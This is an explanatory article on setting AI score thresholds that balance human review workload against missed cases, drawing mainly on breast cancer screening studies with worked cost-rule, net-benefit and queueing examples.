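# Choosing AI score thresholds that trade human workload against missed cases

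## Scores, deciles and cut-offs

Many institutions have to search large numbers of cases for the few that matter, and a growing number of them let an AI system score every case first. People then examine the high-scoring cases closely and the others less closely or not at all. The threshold, also called the cut-off or operating point, is the lowest score at which a case goes to a person, or to a second person. A low threshold takes more human time, and a high one misses more real cases. Tuberculosis programmes, banks and child-welfare agencies face the same choice, but most of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where programmes keep the images and registries record which women later developed cancer.

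In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts taken from a woman without symptoms. This is called double reading. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a further review (arbitration or a consensus meeting) decides whether to call her back for tests. Software can also search the images for suspicious regions and score the whole exam, for example from 1 to 10. Depending on the programme's rules, an exam that scores 4 may go to no radiologist, one or two. Using the score to decide how many people, if any, read each exam is called triage.

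### Counting the errors

The counts below come from Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, who ran Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 117,709 old screening exams from Norway. The table shows what would have happened if radiologists had read only the exams that scored 8 or more. (In reality two radiologists had read every one of them, which is how most of the cancers came to light.)

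| | Cancer | No cancer | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 8–10: people read it | 860 | 36,366 | 37,226 |
| Score 1–7: nobody reads it | 77 | 80,406 | 80,483 |
| All exams | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the process catches, here 860 of 937, or 91.8%. The other 77 are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that the process correctly clears, here 80,406 of 116,772, or 68.9%. The remaining 36,366 healthy women are false positives of the software, and each takes up a radiologist's time even if she is never told. Prevalence is the share of real cases in the group, about 0.8%.

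Another measure is the share of real cases among the exams filtered out, which was 77 in 80,483, or roughly one in a thousand. Papers often report the complement of this figure, the negative predictive value, which here is 99.9%. Even discarding the same number of exams at random would have given 99.2%, because so few of the women had cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the exam. Predictive values start from the score, which the institution does have, but they can change a lot with prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10% probability, the model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%, similar to the values in the mammography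 table. But nearly half of the patients had cancer, so 72% of those above the threshold had a malignant tumour, compared with 2.3% of the women above the threshold in the mammography table. Below the threshold, the figures were 6% and 0.1%.

In these programmes, people decide whether a high score leads to a recall. The recall rate is the share of people called back for further tests. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.9% of its Norwegian exams went to a consensus meeting and 3.2% ended in a recall. Screening found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 exams. Another 1.8 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screen.

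How a study treats interval cancers changes its sensitivity a good deal. The 937 cancers in the table include 200 of them. Leave those out and the sensitivity of the same software, at the same threshold, rises from 91.8% to 98.6%. Some of these tumours were probably invisible at the time of the screen, so counting all of them as misses is harsh, but leaving them out limits the count to cancers that radiologists had already caught. By the harsher standard, ordinary double reading in the data of Hovda and colleagues had a sensitivity of 76.7%. (That is not a fair race with the software. The radiologists recalled 3.2% of women, while the threshold in the table flags 32% of exams.)

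### One curve and the points on it

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7, without changing the software, moves more cancers into the top row of the table, along with more healthy women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that each point on the curve is a different threshold in the same group of patients. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. A worthless test follows the diagonal, and a better one bends closer to the top left. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

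The clearance file of the US Food and Drug Administration for Transpara 2.1.0, FDA (2024), gives three points on one such curve, measured on 5,730 conventional mammograms, of which 750 showed cancer. At a specificity of 70%, the software found 97.4% of the cancers, so it would flag 3,000 of 10,000 healthy women and miss 26 of 1,000 women with cancer. At 80% it found 95.2%, which means 2,000 flagged and 48 missed. At 97% it found 80.8%, which means 300 flagged and 192 missed. The number of extra cancers missed per reading saved therefore isn't constant along the curve. Moving from the first threshold to the second would flag 1,000 fewer healthy women but miss 22 more cancers per 1,000 women with cancer, while moving from the second to the third would flag another 1,700 fewer but miss 144 more.

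A better model moves the whole curve. Larsen and colleagues ran an older version of Transpara, 1.7, on the same exams, and its AUC was 0.908 against 0.928 for version 2.1. With the threshold at 8, the older version would have sent 37,573 exams to people and left 93 cancers unread. The newer one sends slightly fewer exams, 37,226, and leaves 77. No threshold on the old version could have brought the misses down to 77 without sending people at least as many exams as the original 37,573. Gains of that kind come from the developer. The institution that sets the threshold can only choose where on the curve to sit, and an AUC in a brochure gives no hint of where that is. (The usual ROC plot doesn't either, since, as Van Calster and colleagues complain, the thresholds are hard to see on it.)

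### How a vendor builds a scale from 1 to 10

The score a radiologist sees is usually derived from an earlier score computed by the software. Transpara gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. According to Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, a proprietary look-up table then converts the highest region score from all the views into an exam score from 1 to 10.

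*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers calibrated an early version of that scale. They took only the normal exams from a reference collection of screening mammograms and set the boundaries so that about a tenth of them fell into each of the ten bands. The bands are therefore deciles of the normal exams' raw scores. The vendor's description of version 1.7.0, in Innolitics' copy of its clearance file, follows the same rule.

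Those dividing lines are set without using cancer cases. A score of 7 means that the software rated the exam as more suspicious than about six in ten normal exams in the reference collection. It does not mean a 70% chance of cancer, or any other fixed chance.

A threshold on the decile scale therefore sets the human workload. More than 99% of women at a screening have no cancer, so each band holds roughly a tenth of all exams, not only of the normal ones. If people read every exam scoring 6 or more, they read about half of all exams. Only data with known outcomes can show how many cancers are in the other half. Some studies set the threshold directly as a share of exams. Hovda and colleagues, for example, tested a different program, Vara, by labelling the 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of exams with the lowest scores as normal, whatever the scores were.

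The boundaries between bands are fixed raw scores, so if raw scores shift in a new population, the bands no longer hold a tenth of exams each. This may happen where women have denser breasts, the X-ray machines are different or the mix of ages changes. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* that 23.9% of exams with a negative outcome at a hospital in Stavanger fell in band 1. A threshold of 6 would have spared readers 58% of the negative exams there, instead of half. The share in a band can also stay close to a tenth in a new population. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that 10.6% of Australian women at their first screen scored 10.

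The raw score can also vary between identical exposures. Alström and colleagues X-rayed an artificial breast containing one lesion, repeating each exposure five times without changing the settings. At typical clinical settings, the lesion's score ranged from 33 to 56. The vendor's border between low and intermediate risk lies between 42 and 43, so the same lesion could have fallen on either side of it. The study tested only one lesion in one artificial breast, and it doesn't estimate how often real exams cross a cut-off by chance.

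### What happens on either side of the threshold

The most drastic use of a threshold is to filter out cases. Exams below it get a normal result without a radiologist opening them. In a programme with double reading, each filtered exam saves two readings, so filtering out 70% of exams saves 70% of the initial readings. If a filtered exam shows a cancer, no radiologist looks for it until the woman notices symptoms or comes to her next screen. Filtering also avoids some unnecessary recalls, because radiologists no longer see benign lesions with low scores. The American clearance for Transpara does not cover this use. It covers the software as an aid that physicians consult while reading, with a warning against basing decisions solely on its output. Programmes also need a rule for exams that get no score. In the Australian study, 296 of 7,829 exams had none, and there were a few cancers among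 them.

A milder option is to have one radiologist read the low-scoring exams and two read the high-scoring ones. This saves one of the two readings for each exam below the threshold, so the same 70% of exams below it saves only 35% of readings. With 90% below it, the saving is 45%, close to the 44% that the Swedish MASAI trial recorded, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist still reads each low-scoring exam, so the programme loses only the cancers that this radiologist misses and a second would have caught. The 77 cancers in the table would be an upper limit on the loss, and the actual number would probably be well below that. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggested this arrangement as an alternative to leaving exams unread, especially for breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional technique whose images take longer to read.

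The software can also replace one of the two readers. One radiologist reads every exam, the software's flag counts as the second opinion, and people arbitrate when the two disagree. This halves the initial human readings at any threshold, but the threshold affects the amount of arbitration. In a 2023 study by Marinovich, listed in the same review, initial readings fell by 50% at both thresholds tested, while arbitration rose by 305% at one and by 113% at the other, which had the higher specificity.

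Arbitration is slow work, often done by senior staff, so the net saving depends on how much time each arbitration is assumed to take. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The estimated saving was 44.8% if an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, and 30.0% if it takes four times as long. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of British screening services, found 46.4% fewer readings before arbitration and 60.3% more arbitration readings. It put the saving in reader time at 32.1%, and its totals imply that one arbitration reading counts as five ordinary ones. In a service whose radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, the radiographers would save time while the staff who arbitrate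 would have more work.

When software is used as a second reader, people can overrule it even though it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 British women, arbitration removed many false flags but also dismissed some flags on women who turned out to have interval cancers or cancers found at the next round. Lowering the threshold would not help catch these cancers, because the software had already flagged them.

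A variant keeps both human readers and sends the software's extra flags to a further review, which only adds work. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used this approach with a sensitive threshold. The software flagged 1,345 cases, and the reviews led to the detection of 11 additional cancers. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, it flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers. These numbers are too small to reliably estimate what share of additional cancers the stricter threshold would miss.

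### The vendor's default

An institution that never discusses its threshold still uses the one that comes with the software. ScreenPoint classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. It expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 exams in these categories, respectively, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. By default, the program also hides its marks on low-risk exams. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* says this is to limit false positives. That aim is reasonable, but hiding the marks gives up some chance of pointing a radiologist to a cancer.

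A default threshold can suit some groups of patients badly. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) compared default thresholds for chest X-ray software with thresholds fitted to patients at a Munich hospital. For fluid around the lungs in outpatients, the default caught 46.8% of cases and raised an alert on 10.6% of X-rays, while a much lower threshold caught 87.2% and raised an alert on 44.0%. For lung nodules in inpatients, the default may have been too low. A higher threshold cut alerts from 38.7% to 22.0% of X-rays with no loss of sensitivity, though that comparison rests on about eleven nodule cases. Rudolph and colleagues note that users often cannot change these settings. Their own rule was to stop lowering the threshold once another percentage point of sensitivity would add more than a percentage point of alerts. Their experts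 agreed on this rule, which reflects a judgement about radiologists' time, as the vendor's setting did.

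## Theory: setting a threshold from costs, capacity or a sensitivity target

The stopping rule in the Munich chest X-ray study implicitly assigns a value to a radiologist's attention. Decision theory starts with an explicit value and calculates the threshold from it.

### The cost rule

Take a case that has probability p of being real. A review costs c. A reviewer who looks at a real case catches it with probability s, and a real case that slips through costs L. (The unit can be money, minutes or anything else, as long as c and L share it.) If nobody looks, the expected loss is pL. If somebody looks, the institution pays c for certain and still loses p(1 − s)L on average, because reviewers miss things too. Looking is the cheaper option when c + p(1 − s)L is less than pL. Rearranging gives the rule, which is to review the case when

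p > c / (sL).

The threshold rises when reviewers' time becomes more expensive, and falls when a miss becomes more harmful or reviewers get better at spotting real cases. If a miss is as bad as 300 reviews and reviewers spot every real case, the threshold is 1 in 300, or 0.33%.

Suppose that software ranks 10,000 cases, 100 of them real, and that the ranking splits into ten bands of 1,000 cases each:

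| Band, from the top | Real cases in the band | Caught if people review down to here | Reviews per real case in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 89 | 111 |
| 3 | 4 | 93 | 250 |
| 4 | 2 | 95 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 97 | 500 |
| 6 | 1 | 98 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 1 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 100 | – |

If a miss is valued at 300 reviews, the third band is worth reviewing because it yields one real case per 250 reviews, but the fourth isn't because it yields only one per 500. People therefore review 3,000 cases and catch 93 of the 100 real ones. Where to stop depends on the yield of the last band added, not on the average of one real case per 32 reviews across all 3,000. Any value between 250 and 500 reviews per miss leads to the same 3,000 reviews.

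Imperfect reviewers should see fewer cases, because each review prevents less harm. If they catch only 80% of the real cases they see, the threshold rises to 0.42% and the third band is no longer reviewed.

The same formula applies to the decision to add a second reader, but s is then the chance that the second reader catches a case the first would have missed. If one reader catches 80 of 100 cancers and a second adds 10, s is 0.1 and the threshold for a second reading is 3.3%. In the example, only the top band would get a second reading. A programme can therefore set a very low threshold for the first reader and one ten times higher for the second while placing the same value on a missed cancer.

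The formula so far ignores harm to healthy people. Suppose a perfect reader still needlessly recalls 3% of the healthy cases they review, and a needless recall is as bad as 20 reviews. Each healthy case then counts as 1.6 reviews instead of 1, the threshold becomes 0.53%, and the third band is again excluded.

The idea goes back at least to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which covers pattern-recognition machines that may decline to classify an input. In the cost version of Chow's rule, the machine hands a case over when the expected loss from deciding it alone exceeds a fixed cost, c, of handing it over. If the software can only decide "normal" on its own, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability that the case is abnormal and L is the loss from missing it. With perfect reviewers, the software therefore hands a case over when p > c/L.

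*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula for the threshold. If FP, TN, FN and TP are the costs of a false positive, a true negative, a false negative and a true positive, the threshold is (FP − TN) / (FP − TN + FN − TP). Substituting c, 0, L and c + (1 − s)L, in that order, gives c/(sL). Multiplying all four costs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so an institution can express the cost of a missed cancer as a number of reviews instead of a sum of money.

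Elkan also describes an easy mistake to make when assigning costs. The cost table for a well-known set of German credit data assigned 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whoever the customer was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The equivalent mistake in triage is to count the time spent reviewing healthy cases but not the time spent reviewing real ones.

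### Net benefit

Medicine has its own version of this reasoning, called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They took the probability at which a patient would just opt for treatment as a sign of how that patient weighs the two kinds of error. Somebody who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at 9%, is prepared to go through nine needless biopsies for one that finds a cancer. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. The formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* comes down to

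net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all cases.

Here w is the weight of a false positive, which is 1/9 in the biopsy example and t/(1 − t) for any threshold t.

In the ten-band example, a threshold of 1 in 300 makes w equal to 1/299. Reviewing three bands catches 93 real cases and includes 2,907 others. Multiplied by w, those others subtract 9.7, leaving a net benefit of 83.3 per 10,000 cases, equivalent to catching about 83 real cases with no false alarms. Net benefit is 82.6 for two bands, 81.9 for four, 66.9 for reviewing everything and zero for reviewing nothing. It is highest at three bands, the same cutoff the cost rule gives, but changes little between two and four.

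A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody if the rate of real cases among the people it flags is above the threshold. It has a higher net benefit than treating everybody if the rate among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. Both conditions are easy to meet, even with a poorly chosen cut. In the example, reviewing four bands meets both, with 2.4% real cases above the cut and 0.08% below, but reviewing three bands would be better.

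*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes this measure from the net benefit for untreated people. The latter suits triage rather well because it is expressed in reviews saved. Reviewing three bands spares people from reading 6,993 healthy cases. Each of the seven missed cases offsets 299 of those saved reviews, leaving a net saving of 4,900 reviews out of 10,000.

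Setting a threshold from costs requires a value for a missed case. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80, which is 16 times the harm of a needless operation, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At 6%, the model's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 61%.

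The threshold that produced the fewest errors in the same data was much higher, at 31%, with a sensitivity of only 88%. Minimising errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Wynants and colleagues add that no single threshold suits every setting. Where specialist care has a long waiting list, for instance, a false positive does more harm than it does here, because it delays somebody who needs treatment. If nobody can agree on exactly how much worse one error is than the other, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives people would tolerate to find one real case, then checking the model across the range from the lowest to the highest sensible answer.

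### The costs inside the Youden index

Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index appeals because nobody has to discuss costs, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that it contains a cost ratio. In a group with 100 real cases and 9,900 others, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, and 99 extra false alarms lower specificity by the same amount. At this prevalence of 1%, the index therefore gives one miss the same weight as 99 false alarms. In general the ratio is (1 − P)/P, where P is the prevalence.

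Nobody chose this ratio, and oddly, it falls as prevalence rises. At a prevalence of 2%, a miss is worth only 49 false alarms, as though each missed patient mattered half as much because the disease had become more common. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist taking a missed lung cancer more or less seriously depending on how common the disease is in the patient's sex.

With reliable probabilities, maximising the index amounts to flagging every case whose risk is above average. In the ten-band example, that is the top band alone, so people review 1,000 cases and miss 20. Smits objects only to using the index by default. At low prevalence it weights misses heavily, which is roughly what screening calls for. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* makes a similar point about statistical classification in general. Costs are present whether or not anyone states them, so it is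 worth checking that a proposed sensitivity and specificity don't imply an absurd cost ratio. The same check works on a threshold already in use.

### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

The cost rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so the probability must be accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the cases it gives a 1% risk turn out to be real. Suppose the software in the example ranks the cases as before but reports half the true risk. The third band appears at 0.2% and falls below the threshold, so people review 2,000 cases and miss 11 real ones. If the software reports double the true risk, the fourth and fifth bands appear at 0.4%, and people review 5,000 cases. The ROC curve doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the cases.

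A model can rank cases better than another but give less reliable probabilities. A later paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, gives an example with two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61), but some of its predicted risks were inaccurate. A clinic can decide which model to use by comparing their net benefit at its threshold, since neither the AUCs nor the inaccurate risks settle the choice. Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

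Some simple classifiers give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1 but rank the cases in roughly the right order. For these, Elkan advises leaving the scores unchanged and using data to find which score corresponds to the probability threshold set by the cost rule. On a scale from 1 to 10, that means counting the real cases in each score band.

Doing this well takes a lot of old cases. If a band's true rate is 2 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 cases will contain 4 or more real ones about one time in seven, just by chance. In the example, that would lift the fourth band above the threshold and add 1,000 reviews.

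### Fixing the workload or the sensitivity instead

An institution that can't agree on the value of a miss, or would rather not write it down, can fix something else. A fixed workload target starts from the number of cases that people have time for. They take the cases in order of score, starting at the top, and stop when capacity runs out. With room for 20% of the cases in the example, they review 2,000, catch 89 and miss 11. This needs no probabilities and no data on outcomes, only a ranking. (US Bank's caps on money-laundering alerts, which come up among the case reports, also tied the number of alerts to staff.)

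With a fixed sensitivity target, people work down the same ranking until they have caught a set share of the real cases. To catch 95%, they have to review the top 4,000, and the last 1,000 of those reviews find two of the 95 real cases. Since nobody knows in advance which cases are real, people have to set the threshold using old cases with known outcomes and assume new cases will behave the same way.

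These rules are mathematically similar. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways of deciding which cases a machine should hand over: putting a cost on each handover, limiting the error rate among the cases it keeps, and requiring it to keep a minimum share of cases. They proved that the best strategy under all three is to rank cases by expected loss and hand over those above a cutoff, with only the position of the cutoff differing.

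Their result also covers ties, which matter for scores with only ten levels. If people in the example have time for 2,500 cases, no whole-band threshold fits. The solution is to review two bands and a random half of the third, which catches 91 cases on average. (An institution with access to the finer raw scores can do better by taking the upper half of the third band.)

The rules give different thresholds when circumstances change. Suppose the number of real cases doubles in every band, to 200 in all, while the software and the total number of cases stay the same. In this table, each miss adds as much to the total cost as 300 reviews.

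| Rule | Reviewed | Missed | Total cost | Reviewed after doubling | Missed after doubling | Total cost after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 1,000 | 20 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 13,000 |
| 20% workload target | 2,000 | 11 | 5,300 | 2,000 | 22 | 8,600 |
| Cost rule | 3,000 | 7 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 6 | 6,800 |
| 95% sensitivity target | 4,000 | 5 | 5,500 | 4,000 | 10 | 7,000 |

The cost rule necessarily has the lowest total, because the table uses that rule's cost for a miss. Before the doubling, a sensible workload target and a sensible sensitivity target both come within 8% of that total, so an institution in a stable setting may lose little by using either.

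The workload target holds reviewer time constant and lets the number of misses change. When real cases double, so do the misses, and the only sign reviewers have is that they see more real cases. The sensitivity target holds the share of real cases caught constant, so the same doubling raises misses from 5 to 10. It also lets the number of reviews needed to find each real case change. In the fourth band, that number falls from 500 to 250. The fifth band then also contains one real case per 250 reviews, but nobody reviews it because the target has already been met. The cost rule fixes how many reviews finding a real case is worth, and lets both the workload and the sensitivity change.

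The workload under the sensitivity target stays at 4,000 only because the new cases fall into the bands in the same proportions as the old ones. If the software ranks less well, the workload grows. For example, if there are again 100 real cases but they are spread 60, 15, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 across the bands, people must review 6,000 cases under the sensitivity target to catch 95 real ones. Under the workload target they still review 2,000, but they miss 25 real cases. Under the cost rule they review 5,000 and miss 8.

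The cost rule doesn't expand review automatically either. An institution that translated 1 in 300 into a score last year and hasn't changed the score since will still review 3,000 cases after prevalence doubles, and will miss 14. It has to update the probabilities, and Elkan gives a formula for this. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies each case's odds by the new overall odds of a real case and divides by the old overall odds. If prevalence goes from 1% to 2%, a risk of 0.2% becomes about 0.4%, and the fourth and fifth bands qualify for review. The formula assumes that only the mix of real and other cases has changed, and not how either kind looks, so it wouldn't hold after a switch to a new scanner.

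One option that Franc and colleagues analysed, a limit on the error rate among the cases the machine decides alone, is easy to confuse with a sensitivity target. In triage, it caps the share of real cases among those filtered out. With a cap of 1 in 1,000, people in the example review 3,000 cases, because the other 7,000 contain 7 real ones. After the doubling, they have to review 6,000. So a programme that promises to miss "no more than one in a thousand" needs to say whether it means a thousand cases cleared or a thousand people with cancer.

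A workload target also assumes that people review the highest-scoring cases first. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses simulations to show what may happen if they don't. In these, a physician assistant has limited time to answer requests for help with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in the basic version divides that time among the requests at random. Matching the threshold to capacity worked well when capacity was high. When capacity was low, requests competed for the same few slots and a different threshold did better.

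Capacity also affected which model was preferable. A model built with XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, beat one from the hospital software company Epic when there was room for only 5% to 15% of patients. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, shows how to calculate the net benefit an institution can still achieve under such limits.

### A net-benefit proposal for mammography

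Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, proposed setting the threshold of mammography software by net benefit instead of the Youden index. They used the exams of 663,606 patients in Moscow and three AI services, two of which went through three versions each. On average over the seven versions, their method raised sensitivity from 64% to 87% and lowered specificity from 80% to 49%. In 10,000 such exams, it would flag about 67 more abnormal exams and about 3,000 more normal ones, or 45 extra false flags for each extra abnormal exam flagged. The paper's abstract reports a threefold reduction in false positives, but its results show a large increase. Exams counted as abnormal if the radiologist had reported them as suspicious, and the study did not check which of these women had cancer.

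The direction of the change makes sense for screening, but the method is harder to defend because its two formulas differ from standard net benefit. One subtracts weighted true negatives from true positives, so a correctly cleared exam counts against the software. The other subtracts weighted false negatives from false positives, so a false alarm counts in its favour. The threshold is the score at which the two curves cross, and it isn't clear what cost ratio that point represents.

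The results suggest that it may not stand for one at all. Specificity came out between 48% and 51% for every version of every service, while sensitivity ranged from 80% to 99%. Since 97% of the exams were normal, the method in effect told people to look at about half of them, whatever the software. That is close to a fixed workload target of 50%. (For one service the published threshold is higher than the Youden threshold, and so is the sensitivity, which is impossible if higher scores mean more suspicion. A misplaced decimal point seems likely.)

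Pamova and colleagues cite costs to support catching more cancers. A false positive costs the Russian health system up to 4,886 rubles, and treatment costs about 305,000 rubles for a stage 1 cancer and 553,000 for stage 3. If each detection meant treating a cancer at stage 1 instead of stage 3, the standard formula would give a threshold of about 1.9%. This counts only the savings on treatment, so placing any value on the patient's life would lower the threshold.

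### Two thresholds with people in between

In all these examples the software can only clear a case or pass it on. Some systems may also act on a high score, for instance by blocking a payment, leaving people only the cases in the middle. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same arrangement for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. Testing makes sense only between the two thresholds, where the result can change the decision.

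In triage, human review takes the place of the test. Let F be the cost of acting on a case that isn't real, and assume reviewers are always right. Clearing a case without review costs pL on average, acting on it without review costs (1 − p)F on average, and reviewing it costs c whether or not it is real. Review costs least when p is between c/L and 1 − c/F. The lower limit is the same as the cost rule. If L equals the cost of 300 reviews and F the cost of 50, people should review every case with a probability between 0.33% and 98%. In the ten-band example, the top band averages only 8%, so few cases, if any, would pass the upper threshold. A second threshold is more useful where software can often identify real cases with near certainty, as in matching duplicate records.

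Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, criticises the formulas of Pauker and Kassirer for assuming that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. The same objection applies to s in the cost rule. A reader who knows that an exam scored high may look longer and act on fainter signs, so a single average value of s could understate the value of the review.

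In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) set both thresholds from a review budget instead of from costs. For each pair of thresholds, they calculate how many cases fall in between and go to reviewers, and how well the software and reviewers perform together. They then keep the best pair for each budget. If all errors count the same, a review helps most at 50%, where the software is as likely to be wrong as right, so reviewers should see the cases closest to 50%.

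They also ran simulations with 10,000 scores each, most of them close to 0 or 1, and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are real and has a maximum of 1. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93, and each further review added less. On scores from their own record-matching software, F1 was above 0.985 when people reviewed less than 3% of cases.

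That last result is weaker than it looks because Muric and Minton had no correct answers for those records. They calculated F1 by assuming that the software's probabilities were accurate and that reviewers made no mistakes. Software that gave high probabilities to wrong answers would do just as well on this test. The framework is still useful for estimating what a given budget can achieve, provided that somebody has checked the calibration first.

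### Queues and the price of a busy reviewer

The cost rule treats c as fixed, but an hour of a reviewer's time costs more when other cases are waiting. In standard queueing theory, the average wait grows with u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the team is busy. That factor is 1 at 50%, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so a few extra reviews barely affect waits when the team has slack but delay everybody when it is nearly full.

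Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built this into a model of people who check drafts written by AI, such as computer code or replies to customers. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and decides whether to check it properly. The best threshold for that risk has the same form as the simple rule, c/(sL), where c is now the congestion cost of the reviewer's time, s is the effectiveness of checking, and L is the loss from an error that escapes. Unlike the simple rule, the model also sets how long a check should take, with a brief look for drafts just above the threshold and more time for riskier ones.

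The model generates the congestion cost, because checking adds to the queue and a longer queue makes checking more costly. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common and kept everything else the same. The team's busy time rose only from 50% to 62%, but the average wait more than doubled and the threshold rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. Drafts with a one-in-five chance of an error, which the team used to check, now went through unread. Each reviewer in the model behaves sensibly, yet scrutiny falls as errors become more frequent. The parameters are invented and the model has no field data behind it, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

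The ten-band example has the same problem. When the number of real cases doubles, the cost rule requires 5,000 reviews instead of 3,000. If the team can do at most 5,500 in the time available, it goes from 55% busy to 91%, and the queueing factor rises from 1.2 to 10. Each review then costs more, the threshold rises again, and the number of reviews may settle below 5,000. A fixed workload target is the extreme case, in which reviewer time is free until the last slot is full and unavailable after that. An institution that can hire more reviewers should compare their cost with the cases missed because of the higher threshold, instead of treating the congestion as fixed.

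Bartolucci and Vivo point out that their model leaves out people who try to evade detection. In fraud detection or content moderation, people who learn where the threshold lies can stay just under it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some of the checks random, so that no score is entirely safe. Random checks below the threshold would also let the institution directly estimate how many real cases it is filtering out.

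## Retrospective studies: past cases re-sorted at every threshold

In breast screening, a cheaper way to estimate how many cancers a threshold would miss is to run the software on old exams with known outcomes. Researchers count how many exams, and how many cancers, fall below each possible threshold. For exams above the threshold, they normally keep the radiologists' original decisions.

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this in 2019 on 2,652 exams from nine earlier experiments, in which 101 radiologists had read mammograms under test conditions. If nobody read the exams scoring 1 to 5, the workload fell by 47% and 7% of the cancers went unread. If nobody read those scoring 1 or 2, it fell by 17% and 1% of the cancers went unread. (Both savings appear to be shares of the normal exams. That hardly matters in screening, where nearly all exams are normal, but a quarter of this collection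 showed cancer.)

To estimate the effect on accuracy, the researchers changed every radiologist's verdict on a filtered-out exam to the lowest level of suspicion. The average AUC moved by less than 1% at every threshold except the highest, where radiologists read only the exams scoring 10. But the AUC understates the effect of the missed cancers, because it also rises when false alarms are avoided, and filtering out scores 1 to 5 removed 27% of the exams with benign lesions.

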